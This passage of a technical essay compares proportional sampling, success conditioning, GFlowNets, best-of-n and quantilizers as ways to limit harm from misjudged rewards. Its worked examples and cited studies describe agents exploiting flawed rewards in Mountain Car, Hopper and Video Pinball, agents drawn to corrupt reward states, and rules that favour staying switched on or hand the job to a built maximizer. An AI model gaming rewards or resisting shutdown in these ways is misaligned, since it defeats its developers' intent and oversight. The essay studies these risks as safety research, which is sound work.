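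Exact rejection sampling usually takes too many draws to be practical. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the density ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the target doubles the probability of each of 50 successive words, it multiplies the probability of the whole passage by $2^{50}$, so rejection sampling would need at least a million billion draws. A trained policy generates the passage in a single draw, which is the practical reason for training one.

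Many papers use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ options and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-$n$ gives a different distribution from proportional sampling. With $n = 346$, it picks the misjudged plan 29% of the time and a good plan the other 71%, whereas proportional sampling picks an ordinary plan 31% of the time.

*Q-Probe* (2024) limits computation by drawing a fixed number $k$ of texts from the base model. It then picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is a learned score. As $k$ grows, the resulting distribution approaches the KL-regularized optimum. With a small $k$, it stays close to the base distribution because the method can only pick from the texts it drew. For the thousand plans and $k=10$, it picks the misjudged plan just under 1% of the time.

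Markov chain Monte Carlo needs neither a bound nor the value of $Z$, which is why Deleu and colleagues present it as an alternative when $Z$ is too hard to compute. In its simplest form, with a uniform base distribution, it starts at some option $x$, proposes a random change to $x'$, and accepts the change with probability $R(x')/R(x)$, or always if $x'$ has the higher reward. After a rejection it stays at $x$ and counts it again. If proposing $x'$ from $x$ is as likely as proposing $x$ from $x'$, a chain that already follows the target distribution moves from $x$ to $x'$ as often as it moves back, so its distribution stays the same. From other starting points the chain approaches the target, but this can take a long time. With proposals drawn uniformly from the thousand plans, a chain that reaches the misjudged plan stays there for an average of 529 steps. Approaching the target can take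 far longer if the proposals are small edits and the good options lie in separate clusters with poor ones between them.

### Conditioning on success

If a draw of $x$ "succeeds" with probability $R(x)/R_{\max}$, rejection sampling returns a draw from the base distribution conditioned on success. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues' optimum is the original model conditioned on "yes". Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, handles rewards between 0 and 1 in the same way, by labeling each attempt a success with probability equal to its reward. A policy's success rate then equals its average reward.

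Developers apply this idea when they collect a language model's attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Imitation is the only explicit objective, but Russo proves that exact conditioning also solves an optimization problem. For a single choice, it achieves the highest average reward of any rule within a certain $\chi^2$ divergence of the base, where the $\chi^2$ divergence is the variance of the density ratio under $b$. (For tasks with several steps, the theorem concerns a first-order approximation to the improvement.) The rewards and the base determine this limit, which equals the variance of the reward under $b$ divided by the square of its average. The relative gain in average reward equals the same quantity. For example, if three options have rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and are equally likely under $b$, conditioning raises the average reward from 3.33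 to 4.6, a gain of 38%, and the $\chi^2$ divergence is 0.38.

This is the constrained version of the earlier objective that used $R$ itself as the utility and a squared penalty instead of KL divergence.

If the options have nearly equal rewards, conditioning hardly changes anything. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If each machine is equally likely to be picked at first, conditioning on a payout raises the better machine's probability from 50% to 50.5%, only 1% of the way to always picking it.

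Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study repeated success conditioning, where each round uses the previous round's policy as its base. In a problem with a single choice, $k$ rounds give a distribution proportional to $b(x)R(x)^k$, so two rounds have the same effect as halving the temperature. On Russo's two machines, the policy chooses the better one 99% of the time after 230 rounds. Brun and Sun prove that in a broad class of sequential problems, the policy's value also converges to the best achievable with actions that the original policy sometimes took. A developer who keeps retraining a model on its own successes therefore lowers the temperature each time, and the model converges toward maximizing reward.

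Russo finds a similar connection with REINFORCE. The first gradient step toward imitating successful attempts points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. REINFORCE then collects new attempts after every such step. Success conditioning doesn't maximize the success rate only because its base distribution stays fixed, so it keeps fitting the original attempts.

### Averages under a random policy

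On a tree, the flow through a partial object is the sum of the rewards of all the finished objects below it. The expected reward of a policy that picks every next step at random is an average over the same objects, and converting this average into the sum requires only the number of choices at each step. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this observation, which generalizes an observation from the original GFlowNet paper.

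Suppose a tree's left branch ends in two leaves with rewards 1 and 3, and its right branch ends in four leaves with reward 1 each. A random policy earns 2 on average from the left branch and 1 from the right. Multiplying these averages by the number of leaves in each branch gives a flow of 4 for both branches.

| | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the leaves | 1, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
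| Average reward under random choice | 2 | 1 |
| Number of choices | 2 | 4 |
| Flow | 4 | 4 |

The proportional sampler therefore goes left with probability 1/2, and from there picks the leaf with reward 3 with probability 3/4. It reaches that leaf with probability 3/8, which is the leaf's share of the total reward. A policy that used the random averages without rescaling would go left with probability 2/3 and reach the same leaf with probability 1/2.

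Rescaling a value afterwards works only if the numbers of choices on the way to each leaf below it have the same product. This fails at the top of this tree, where the average is 1.5 and the total is 8. He et al. instead scale the final rewards first, multiplying each leaf's reward by the numbers of choices met along the way, which is 2 × 2 for the left leaves and 2 × 4 for the right ones. The scaled rewards are 4 and 12 on the left, and 8 for each leaf on the right. A random policy now averages 8 in either branch and 8 at the start. Dividing each average by the product of the numbers of choices met before that point gives flows of 4 in each branch and 8 at the start. This works because a random policy reaches a leaf with probability one over the product of the numbers of choices, which cancels the scaling factor.

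The agreement with maximum-entropy RL comes from these same sums. On a tree, they are the exponentials of the soft values, and random policy evaluation computes them as rescaled averages. It has no entropy bonus and never improves the policy it evaluates, but it does need a last step in which a new policy uses the flows to choose where to go. Without that step, the learner has only estimates, and other rules could use similar estimates differently. For example, He et al. cite Laidlaw et al. (2023), who found that always taking the action with the highest value under random play can compete with PPO in several standard games.

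When several paths lead to the same object, the scaling factor must also divide by the number of ways into each state. For a path through states $s_0,\ldots,s_t$ it is

$$g=\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\frac{A(s_i)}{B(s_{i+1})},$$

where $A$ counts the arrows out of a state and $B$ the arrows into it. He and colleagues prove that the values equal the flows times $g$ if every path to a given state has the same $g$. The flows are those of a backward policy that splits evenly among the arrows into each state.

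The earlier graph with three objects passes this test. Its factors are 4 for $x_3$, 2 for $x_4$ by either route, and 4 for $x_5$. The expected reward under a random policy is then 3 at both middle states, and dividing it by 2 gives the correct flow of 1.5 at each.

Building a set by adding elements also satisfies the condition, because both counts depend only on the size of the set. Grids fail it at their edges, where fewer moves are available. For example, take a grid two squares wide and three high, with moves right, up or stop. A policy that reaches the square diagonally next to the start by going right and then up has $g=3$, while one that goes up and then right has $g=4.5$. So the method doesn't apply to the hypergrids that much GFlowNet research relies on.

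He and colleagues first checked the theorem on a set-building problem small enough to list every state, and the rescaled values matched the flows. They then trained networks to design DNA sequences, RNA sequences and small molecules, after changing the construction rules in a few cases so that the condition held. They compared the method with four GFlowNet losses and two forms of soft Q-learning. On DNA and molecules the methods performed similarly. On RNA sequences of 14 letters, random policy evaluation was well ahead on all four targets:

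| RNA target | Accuracy, random policy evaluation | Accuracy, best other method | High-reward groups, random policy evaluation | High-reward groups, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 89.6 | 42 | 34 |
| 2 | 100 | 90.0 | 46 | 32 |
| 3 | 100 | 81.8 | 52 | 31 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 79.1 | 90 | 79 |

"Accuracy" here is the average reward of the policy's samples as a percentage of the average reward under the target distribution, capped at 100. A policy that simply maximized reward would also score 100, so the RNA results show that the method finds many good sequences, but not that it samples them in the right proportions. The evidence for the proportions comes from the proof and the small set-building test.

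Scale may also limit the method. Four letters in 14 positions give 268 million possible sequences, and a random policy rarely finds the best ones, so the network has to generalize from mediocre examples. He et al. acknowledge that the method could be weaker when paths are very long.

### When actions have random outcomes

Suppose an agent can take action A, which always gives a reward of 4, or action B, which gives 10 or 0.1 with equal chance. The base distribution picks each action with equal probability.

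To condition on success, the agent picks an action at random, observes the outcome, and keeps the attempt with probability $R/10$. It keeps 40% of the attempts with A. With B, it keeps every good outcome and 1% of the bad ones, or 50.5% of attempts overall. B therefore makes up 50.5/90.5, or 56%, of the attempts it keeps. The actions appear among the kept attempts in proportion to their expected rewards, 4 for A and 5.05 for B.

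Maximizing the regularized objective, expected log reward plus entropy, weights each action by the exponential of its expected log reward. A's weight is still 4. For B, the logarithms of 10 and 0.1 cancel, so its weight is 1 and the agent picks it only 20% of the time.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 4 | 5.05 | 56% |
| Expected log reward plus entropy | 4 | 1 | 20% |

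Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where the two part ways. Levine attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step of a task, which is "yes" with probability $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the utility of the step. Conditioning on every answer being "yes" gives a distribution over actions. With $r=\log R$, up to a constant, this is success conditioning. Working backward from the end of the task, exact conditioning and maximum-entropy RL value an action as follows:

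$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{cond}}(s,a) &= r(s,a)+\log E\big[\exp V(s')\big],\\
Q_{\text{reg}}(s,a) &= r(s,a)+E\big[V(s')\big].
\end{aligned}$$

If the action leads to a single next state $s'$, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the two lines are equal. If there are several possible next states, the first line is larger unless those states all have the same value. The first line gives B a value of log 5.05, or 1.62, and the second gives it zero. Both lines give A a value of 1.39.

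The discrepancy arises because conditioning changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as actions. Of the attempts with B that the agent keeps, 99% had the good outcome. Conditioning still gives the optimum of a regularized objective, but one that also lets the agent change the coin's odds, subject to a KL penalty. The best score on that problem is log 4.525, or 1.51, while an agent that can't change the odds can reach at most log 2.5, or 0.92. Levine's correction holds the outcome probabilities fixed and lets only the policy vary, which turns the first line into the second.

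Russo makes the same point about imitation, which can copy the actions of successful attempts but not their luck. In the example, the attempts the agent keeps have an average reward of 7.29. An agent that copies their actions earns an average of 4.59, barely more than the 4.53 from choosing actions uniformly at random.

Levine describes exact conditioning as risk-seeking, which is true relative to the utility $\log R$. Relative to $R$ itself, it is risk-neutral, because each action's weight is its average reward. The choice between exact conditioning and the regularized rule matters most when outcomes can be very bad. If B's bad outcome has a reward of one in a million instead of 0.1, conditioning still picks B 56% of the time, while the regularized rule picks it about once in 1,300 times. The regularized rule's caution comes from the logarithm, not the entropy term, and whether it is appropriate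 depends on what the rewards measure.

In practice, developers often count an attempt as a success only if its reward passes a threshold, which can make a risk-neutral method favor risky options. Suppose B gave a reward of 7 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 3.55, and success meant a reward above 5. Conditioning on success would then always choose B, although A is better on average. Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 slot machines. One reliably gives about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold helps single out the reliable machine, but a very high one favors the volatile machines and leaves the policy worse than before.

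A GFlowNet's usual target is to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because *GFlowNet Foundations* proves that in a random environment there may be no policy that does so. In the first example, the outcome with reward 10 would have to appear a hundred times as often as the one with reward 0.1, but B always produces them equally often.

When actions have random outcomes, training an ordinary GFlowNet can miss the target distribution even where a policy could reach it. In *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a small example in which two outcomes should have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, but the trained network produces them with probabilities of 5/12 and 7/12. They split each step in two, so that the policy chooses an action and then a learned model of the environment supplies the outcome. On a grid where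 a quarter of the moves went in a random direction, this method matched the target more closely than ordinary GFlowNets, which missed some of the high-reward corners on larger grids. It also beat PPO and Markov chain Monte Carlo.

The equations in that remedy can still have no solution. Half the flow through B would have to equal 10, and the other half would have to equal 0.1. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games*, instead require only that the flow through a random step equal the average of the flows after it. B then has a flow of 5.05, and the agent picks it 56% of the time, the same as under conditioning. They prove that on a tree these equations have exactly one solution.

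Jiralerspong and colleagues tested the idea on designing eight-letter DNA sequences, where the environment sometimes replaced the chosen letter with a random one. Their networks found better and more varied sequences than the earlier method when the rewards were raised to a high power, which makes the earlier equations hardest to satisfy. They also applied the idea to games by treating the opponent as a source of random outcomes. In Connect-4, two such networks learned by playing each other, and the resulting player won almost every game against an open-source version of AlphaZero. The strongest players used a reward of at least $e^{10}$ for a win, 1 for a draw and $e^{-10}$ or less for a loss (before an adjustment for the number of available moves), so they sampled at a very low temperature.

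Even when the choices fix the object, a noisy score can make rejection sampling and trajectory balance sample from different distributions. Suppose half of a text's readers rate it 10 and the rest rate it 0.1. Rejection sampling with one reader per draw gives the text a weight of 5.05, the average rating. Trajectory balance minimizes a squared error in the logarithm of the reward, so it settles on the average logarithm, which gives a weight of 1. A designer who wants the two procedures to agree has to combine the ratings into one score for each text before sampling.

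## Is a proportional sampler a kind of quantilizer?

A quantilizer draws at random from the best few percent of a base distribution instead of always taking the best option. Jessica Taylor introduced it in a 2016 paper as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility in powerful AI systems, and proved a limit on the harm it can do relative to the base distribution. Proportional sampling has a guarantee of the same form, but its strength depends on the rewards. The guarantee is strong if the rewards are nearly equal and almost useless if one option scores far above the rest.

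### What a quantilizer guarantees

To build a $q$-quantilizer, rank the options by utility and go down the list from the top until the options passed have a total base probability of $q$. The quantilizer draws only from this top group and gives each option in it the probability

$$Q(x)=\frac{b(x)}{q}.$$

The last option in the group may get less probability if only part of its base probability fits within $q$. With $q=1$ the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, and as $q$ falls toward zero it approaches a maximizer.

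With an even base over the thousand plans, the 10% quantilizer draws from the top 100, which are the 99 good plans and the misjudged one. It picks the misjudged plan 1% of the time.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests using human behavior as the base distribution, with each action weighted by how likely a person is to take it. Suppose the system's task is to reduce cancer rates. Spreading another fatal illness would do so, and a badly specified utility function might rank that plan first. People would almost never choose it, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it either.

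To make this precise, let $c(x)$ be a cost that the utility function leaves out. It may be any function that is never negative, and the designer doesn't need to know it. Since the quantilizer multiplies no base probability by more than $1/q$,

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_x Q(x)c(x)\le\sum_x\frac{b(x)}{q}c(x)=\frac{E_b[c]}{q}.$$

A 10% quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times the expected damage of its base, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. If the misjudged plan does 1,000 units of damage and the other plans do none, the expected damage is 1 unit for an even draw, 10 for the 10% quantilizer, and 346 for proportional sampling.

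Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves higher utility under the same guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version of the proof in two steps.

The first step is to show that a rule's largest density ratio determines its worst-case expected cost. Take any rule $p$ whose largest density ratio, $t=p(a)/b(a)$, occurs at option $a$. Suppose the designer knows only that the base $b$ has an expected cost of at most $k$. All of that cost could come from $a$, with $c(a)=k/b(a)$. The base's expected cost is then $k$, and the rule's is $p(a)k/b(a)=tk$. The designer therefore cannot guarantee a bound below $tk$ for this rule, and cannot guarantee any bound if the rule sometimes picks an option that the base never picks.

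The second step shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all rules with density ratios of at most $1/q$. Let $M$ be the utility of the last option in the top group. For any such rule $p$,

$$E_Q[u]-E_p[u]=\sum_x\big(Q(x)-p(x)\big)\big(u(x)-M\big),$$

because both sets of probabilities add up to one and the terms in $M$ cancel. Where $u(x)$ is above $M$, the quantilizer already gives the option as much probability as the cap allows, so neither factor is negative. Where $u(x)$ is below $M$, the quantilizer gives the option none, so neither factor is positive. No term in the sum is ever negative, so $p$ can't have the higher expected utility.

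A commenter on the post *explained simply quantilizers* regards this theorem as the important part of Taylor's work, because the general idea of staying close to a safe policy has become standard through fine-tuning with a KL penalty. But a KL penalty doesn't cap the density ratio.

### The same bound for proportional sampling

A proportional sampler's density ratio is $R(x)/Z_b$, where $Z_b$ is the average reward under the base. The largest ratio belongs to the option with the highest reward, so

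$$E_p[c]\le\frac{R_{\max}}{E_b[R]}\,E_b[c].$$

This is the guarantee of a quantilizer with $q=E_b[R]/R_{\max}$, and by the first step of Taylor's proof it can't be improved without knowing more about the cost. (The same ratio gave the expected number of draws in rejection sampling.)

If all rewards lie between 0.9 and 1.1, $q$ is at least about 0.82, and the sampler can do only slightly more harm than its base. For three equally likely options with rewards of 1, 3 and 6, $q$ is 0.56, and the expected cost is at most 1.8 times the base's. For the thousand plans, $q$ is 0.00289, so the sampler has the same guarantee as a quantilizer that draws from the top 0.3% of plans, or the top three.

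The quantilizer also achieves a higher average log reward than the proportional sampler for the same guarantee (3.90 versus 3.18). With $q=0.00289$, it picks the misjudged plan 34.6% of the time, as often as the sampler does. The rest of the time it picks good plans, whereas the sampler picks ordinary plans 31.1% of the time.

A designer could instead raise the sampler's temperature to about 2.8, where the largest density ratio falls to 10 and the sampler is as safe as the 10% quantilizer. The sampler then picks the misjudged plan only 1% of the time. But it picks a good plan only 20% of the time, compared with 99% for the quantilizer, because raising the temperature also brings the probabilities of good and ordinary plans closer together.

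There is also an exact relationship between the two rules. A proportional sampler is a quantilizer that chooses its own strictness at random. To see this, write $Q_t$ for the base distribution restricted to options with a reward above $t$. Every reward is the length of the interval of thresholds below it, so the sampler's distribution splits into

$$\frac{b(x)R(x)}{Z_b}=\int_0^{R_{\max}}\frac{P_b(R>t)}{Z_b}\,Q_t(x)\,dt,$$

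where $P_b(R>t)$ is the base probability of a reward above $t$. The fractions under the integral add up to one because $P_b(R>t)$, integrated over all thresholds, is the average reward.

Of the thousand plans, all pass a threshold below 1, the top 100 pass one from 1 to 10, and only the misjudged plan passes one from 10 to 1,000. So a proportional sampler behaves as if it drew uniformly from all plans 34.6% of the time, ran a 10% quantilizer 31.1% of the time, and maximized the other 34.3% of the time, with nearly all the danger coming from the maximizing.

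Conversely, proportional sampling is quantilization when the options in the top group have a reward of 1 and all others have 0. This case covers language models that learn from a pass-or-fail checker. If 5% of a model's answers pass, then sampling only from its passing answers multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 20, no matter which answers the checker misjudges.

### Why a KL limit is weaker

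The next table compares several rules on the thousand plans. Best-of-10 breaks ties at random.

| Rule | Misjudged plan | Good plans | Ordinary plans | KL | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 34.6% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 2.12 | 346 |
| 10% quantilizer | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 2.30 | 10 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 64.1% | 34.9% | 0.89 | 9.96 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.91 | 1,000 |

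The 10% quantilizer has a larger KL divergence from the base distribution than the proportional sampler does, yet it picks the misjudged plan about one thirty-fifth as often. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every plan it uses by 10, so its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.303. The proportional sampler changes the probabilities of most plans by less but multiplies the misjudged plan's probability by 346, which the logarithm reduces to 5.8 before averaging.

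A cap of $1/q$ on the density ratio always keeps KL at or below $\log(1/q)$, but a limit on KL doesn't cap the density ratio. It does give a weaker guarantee. Let $A$ be any group of options, such as all the disastrous ones. Sorting the options into $A$ and everything else can only reduce the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|b)\ge p(A)\log\frac{p(A)}{b(A)}+(1-p(A))\log\frac{1-p(A)}{1-b(A)}.$$

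The parts that depend only on $p(A)$ are minus the entropy of a two-way choice, which is never below $-\log 2$. The part with $1-b(A)$ is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is

$$p(A)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\|b)+\log 2}{\log(1/b(A))}.$$

For the misjudged plan, with a KL of 2.118, the bound is (2.118 + 0.693)/6.908, or 41%. The proportional sampler picks that plan 34.6% of the time. The bound can't be much lower, because a rule designed to favor the misjudged plan could pick it 40% of the time at the same KL.

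This bound shrinks very slowly as the disaster becomes rarer. If the base picks the misjudged plan once in a million draws instead of once in a thousand, a rule with a KL of 2.118 can still pick it 19% of the time. A 10% quantilizer would pick it at most once in 100,000 draws. A KL limit is therefore a poor safeguard against disasters that a carefully chosen base distribution makes extremely rare.

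Other divergences lie between the average and the worst case. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Rényi divergences, a family whose order $\alpha$ sets how much weight large density ratios receive. The divergence equals KL at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as $\alpha$ grows.

The $\chi^2$ divergence, the variance of the density ratio under the base, corresponds to $\alpha=2$. It limits the probability of a disaster to $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,b(A)}$, where $b(A)$ is the disaster's probability under the base. As $b(A)$ shrinks, this bound falls with its square root, much faster than the KL bound. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs problems in which neither a light nor a heavy KL penalty works well, and recommends a $\chi^2$ penalty for fine-tuning language models.

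By Russo's theorem, proportional sampling already works within a $\chi^2$ limit. For the thousand plans the limit is 120, which allows the misjudged plan a share of up to 34.8%. Proportional sampling gives it almost that much.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ comes close to quantilization and is easier to run. It can return $x$ only if $x$ appears among its $n$ draws, and the chance of this is at most $n\,b(x)$. The density ratio is therefore at most $n$, and the guarantee on hidden costs is the same as for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its KL divergence is at most

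$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=10$ this is 1.40. The actual figure for the thousand plans is lower, 0.89, because so many plans tie.

Taylor's theorem implies that best-of-$n$ can't beat the matching quantilizer on utility, and here it does noticeably worse. It picks an ordinary plan 35% of the time, because that is how often none of its ten draws is from the top 100. But it needs exactly ten draws and no estimate of where the top 10% begins.

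These guarantees apply to a single choice and can weaken quickly over a series of choices. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an action is harmless once but causes a disaster if taken ten times in a row, and the base takes it 10% of the time. Over ten steps, the base causes the disaster once in ten billion runs. If the action scores highest at each step, applying a 10% quantilizer to each step separately causes the disaster every time. A 10% quantilizer that ranks whole ten-step plans would cause it at most once in a billion runs.

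Blockwise best-of-$n$, which writes a text in blocks and keeps the best of $n$ versions of each, has this weakness. *Theoretical guarantees* reports that it reaches similar combinations of reward and KL with an $n$ about one tenth as large. Over $k$ blocks, though, the density ratio can reach $n^k$, which is 1,024 for ten blocks with two versions of each.

A perfectly trained GFlowNet avoids this problem within a single object, because its density ratio is $R(x)/Z_b$ however many steps the construction takes.

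### Ranking and size of the score

Quantilizers and best-of-$n$ use only the order of the scores, so a designer can replace rewards with their logarithms or tenth powers and get the same behavior. There is no temperature to match, and the confusion between reward and log reward that spoiled some of the GFlowNet comparisons can't arise.

Proportional sampling uses the size of each score, so the size of an error matters. The 10% quantilizer picks the misjudged plan 1% of the time whether its score is 11 or a million:

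| Score of the misjudged plan | 10% quantilizer | Proportional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 19 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 34.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.8% |

So the proportional sampler is slightly safer if errors are smaller than about twice the score of a good plan, but far more dangerous if they can be large. A designer who fears large errors can cap the rewards before sampling, which has the same effect as setting a low bound in rejection sampling.

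Ignoring the size of the score lowers the average result when the score is accurate. If the last plan were worth 1,000, the 10% quantilizer would pick it only 1% of the time and average 19.9, while the proportional sampler would average about 350. A designer can't tell from the scores alone whether the last plan's score is accurate.

### When quantilizing is the wrong choice

The guarantee assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey considers the case where it might also make an action better. In Carey's setup, an action's true value is its explicit reward plus a hidden part. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution.

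If there is a limit on how good the hidden part can be but none on how bad, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the limit is instead on how bad it can be, either maximizing the explicit reward or copying the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only exact copying gives any guarantee.

For the last case, suppose people choose two actions equally often, one with a hidden value of minus one million and the other with a hidden value of plus one million, so that the average is zero. A rule that chooses the first action 51% of the time loses 20,000 on average. Proportional sampling also changes the base's proportions unless all rewards are equal, so it has no guarantee in this case either.

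The essay *when to use quantilization* describes this last case as realistic for a fully autonomous system, whose actions may have far-reaching consequences of both kinds. It presents narrower tasks as more promising, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the demonstrations already avoid the dangers that the explicit reward omits.

It also warns against combining imitation with optimization more simply, by choosing the action that maximizes utility plus a bonus for being common in the base. Such a system settles on a single action, which may carry all of the hidden cost. The KL-regularized objective does not lead to a single action because it includes an entropy term.

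Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a reward that can be exploited. In Mountain Car, the explicit reward was the car's displacement to the right, while the true goal was to reach the finish line quickly. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the true goal was to keep moving. In Video Pinball, players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalized. Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate only the top fraction of human demonstrations.

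The reinforcement learning agents exploited the explicit reward in all three environments and did worse than the quantilizers on the true score. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but in the other two environments quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Pinball, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help most. Each quantilizer also learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, and the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

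### Who chose the base?

A bound of ten times the base's expected cost is useful only if the base is safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. It then raises the questions of where a trusted heap would come from and how a designer could estimate the base's expected error.

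With plain entropy regularization, the base is uniform over sequences of actions, or over finished objects in a GFlowNet. Nobody has examined either distribution and judged it safe. A uniform distribution over keystrokes mostly produces gibberish. It also makes a destructive command as likely as a harmless one of the same length, whereas people type the destructive command far less often.

The choice of base can matter more than the choice between the two rules. Suppose people would choose the misjudged plan once in a million times and otherwise choose equally often among the other 999 plans. Proportional sampling with this human base picks the misjudged plan about once in 1,900 draws, although the plan's score is still 1,000. The 10% quantilizer picks it once in 100 draws with a uniform base and once in 100,000 with the human base.

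Another example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. Its quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. If high rewards are common enough, at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the threshold is well chosen, this agent loses on average no more than about 6% of the maximum reward compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. An agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of that maximum.

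They then argue that other kinds of randomness are worse. In their example, one action leads to a good state and every other action leads to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. With 100 actions, a softmax policy, which draws actions from a Boltzmann distribution, ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time. The quantilizing agent chooses each state half the time.

The quantilizer's advantage comes entirely from the base distribution. Everitt and colleagues have the softmax policy choose among actions but the quantilizer choose among states. If both choose among states, proportional sampling also picks the corrupt state about half the time. If both choose among actions, a 50% quantilizer picks it every time. The same bias favors molecules with many construction paths. Everitt and colleagues account for this danger in their general version of the quantilizer, which requires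 the policies it samples from to earn their rewards in different states, but they describe that version as unsuitable for practical use.

A uniform base over outcomes is biased toward whatever most outcomes have in common. Suppose 900 of 1,000 possible outcomes require a system to stay switched on, and a designer assigns utilities to the outcomes at random. A quantilizer with a uniform base then picks one of those 900 outcomes 90% of the time on average, whatever $q$ is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes both this quantilizer and maximizers among the rules that a change of utility function can redirect. It shows that, under most utility functions, such rules favor the larger set of outcomes, which usually means keeping options open. A base drawn from people who normally allow a shutdown would have less of this bias.

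Quantilizers are also not designed to preserve quantilization. A system with a loosely defined goal might reach it by building a maximizer and handing over the job. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such a step is rare under its base. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer still has no particular reason to use quantilization in the systems it builds or in improved versions of itself, so here too the protection depends on the base.

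### Is the safety worth the cost?

Quantilizing is easy when $q$ is large. For example, rejection sampling needs only ten draws on average for a 10% quantilizer. Rejection sampling becomes impractical when $q$ is very small, and a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

The methods in the earlier sections offer a partial answer, since a GFlowNet with a reward of 1 above the threshold and nearly 0 below it aims at a quantilizer's distribution. But small training errors can destroy the quantilizer's guarantee. For example, a perfect 10% quantilizer would pick a plan with a base probability of one in a million at most once in 100,000 draws. A trained network that picks this plan 1% of the time can be within a KL divergence of 0.06 from the perfect quantilizer, yet its density ratio for the plan is 10,000.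 An almost perfect loss therefore doesn't guarantee a bound on the worst case.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reject quantilizers on other grounds in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy. Three of them (Everitt, Krakovna and Legg) also worked on the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards. Shah and colleagues expect a "significant performance cost" because the method restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and they don't consider the safeguard worth that loss. They also acknowledge that most ways of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems, so their view of the performance loss is a prediction.

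How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on how often the base already does well. Among the thousand plans, one in ten is good or better, so the 10% quantilizer gives up little unless the top score is accurate. But suppose the task is to prove a theorem, and the base writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts. A 10% quantilizer then succeeds at most once in 100 million attempts. For tasks far beyond what the base can do, the DeepMind objection seems right, and it follows from the same cap that makes the quantilizer safe. A proportional sampler has no fixed cap. With a high enough reward for a correct proof, it would produce one almost every time, just as it would pick a misjudged plan with a high enough score.

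Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. This is nearly the opposite of DeepMind's conclusion, though they weren't replying to it. They argue that developers can't state exactly what they want, and that training never produces a system that exactly satisfies the stated objective. Under strong optimization, these gaps can lead to behavior that works against the developer's intent, and nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much.

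Even if *Embedded Agency* is right that some limit is necessary, its argument doesn't single out quantilization, and it leaves the question of cost open. Its point about the breaking point also applies to the choice of $q$, which it describes as a knob. Performance appears to improve as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. The $1/q$ bound gives the rate at which the permitted risk grows, but only as a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, which someone still has to estimate.

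## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Reward errors do the least harm when they are unrelated to an option's quality. A proportional sampler then shifts toward better options exactly as it would with perfect rewards. The sampler does much worse if a few errors are enormous, or if bad options tend to have their rewards overestimated the most. A KL penalty does not reliably protect against either problem.

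### Errors unrelated to quality

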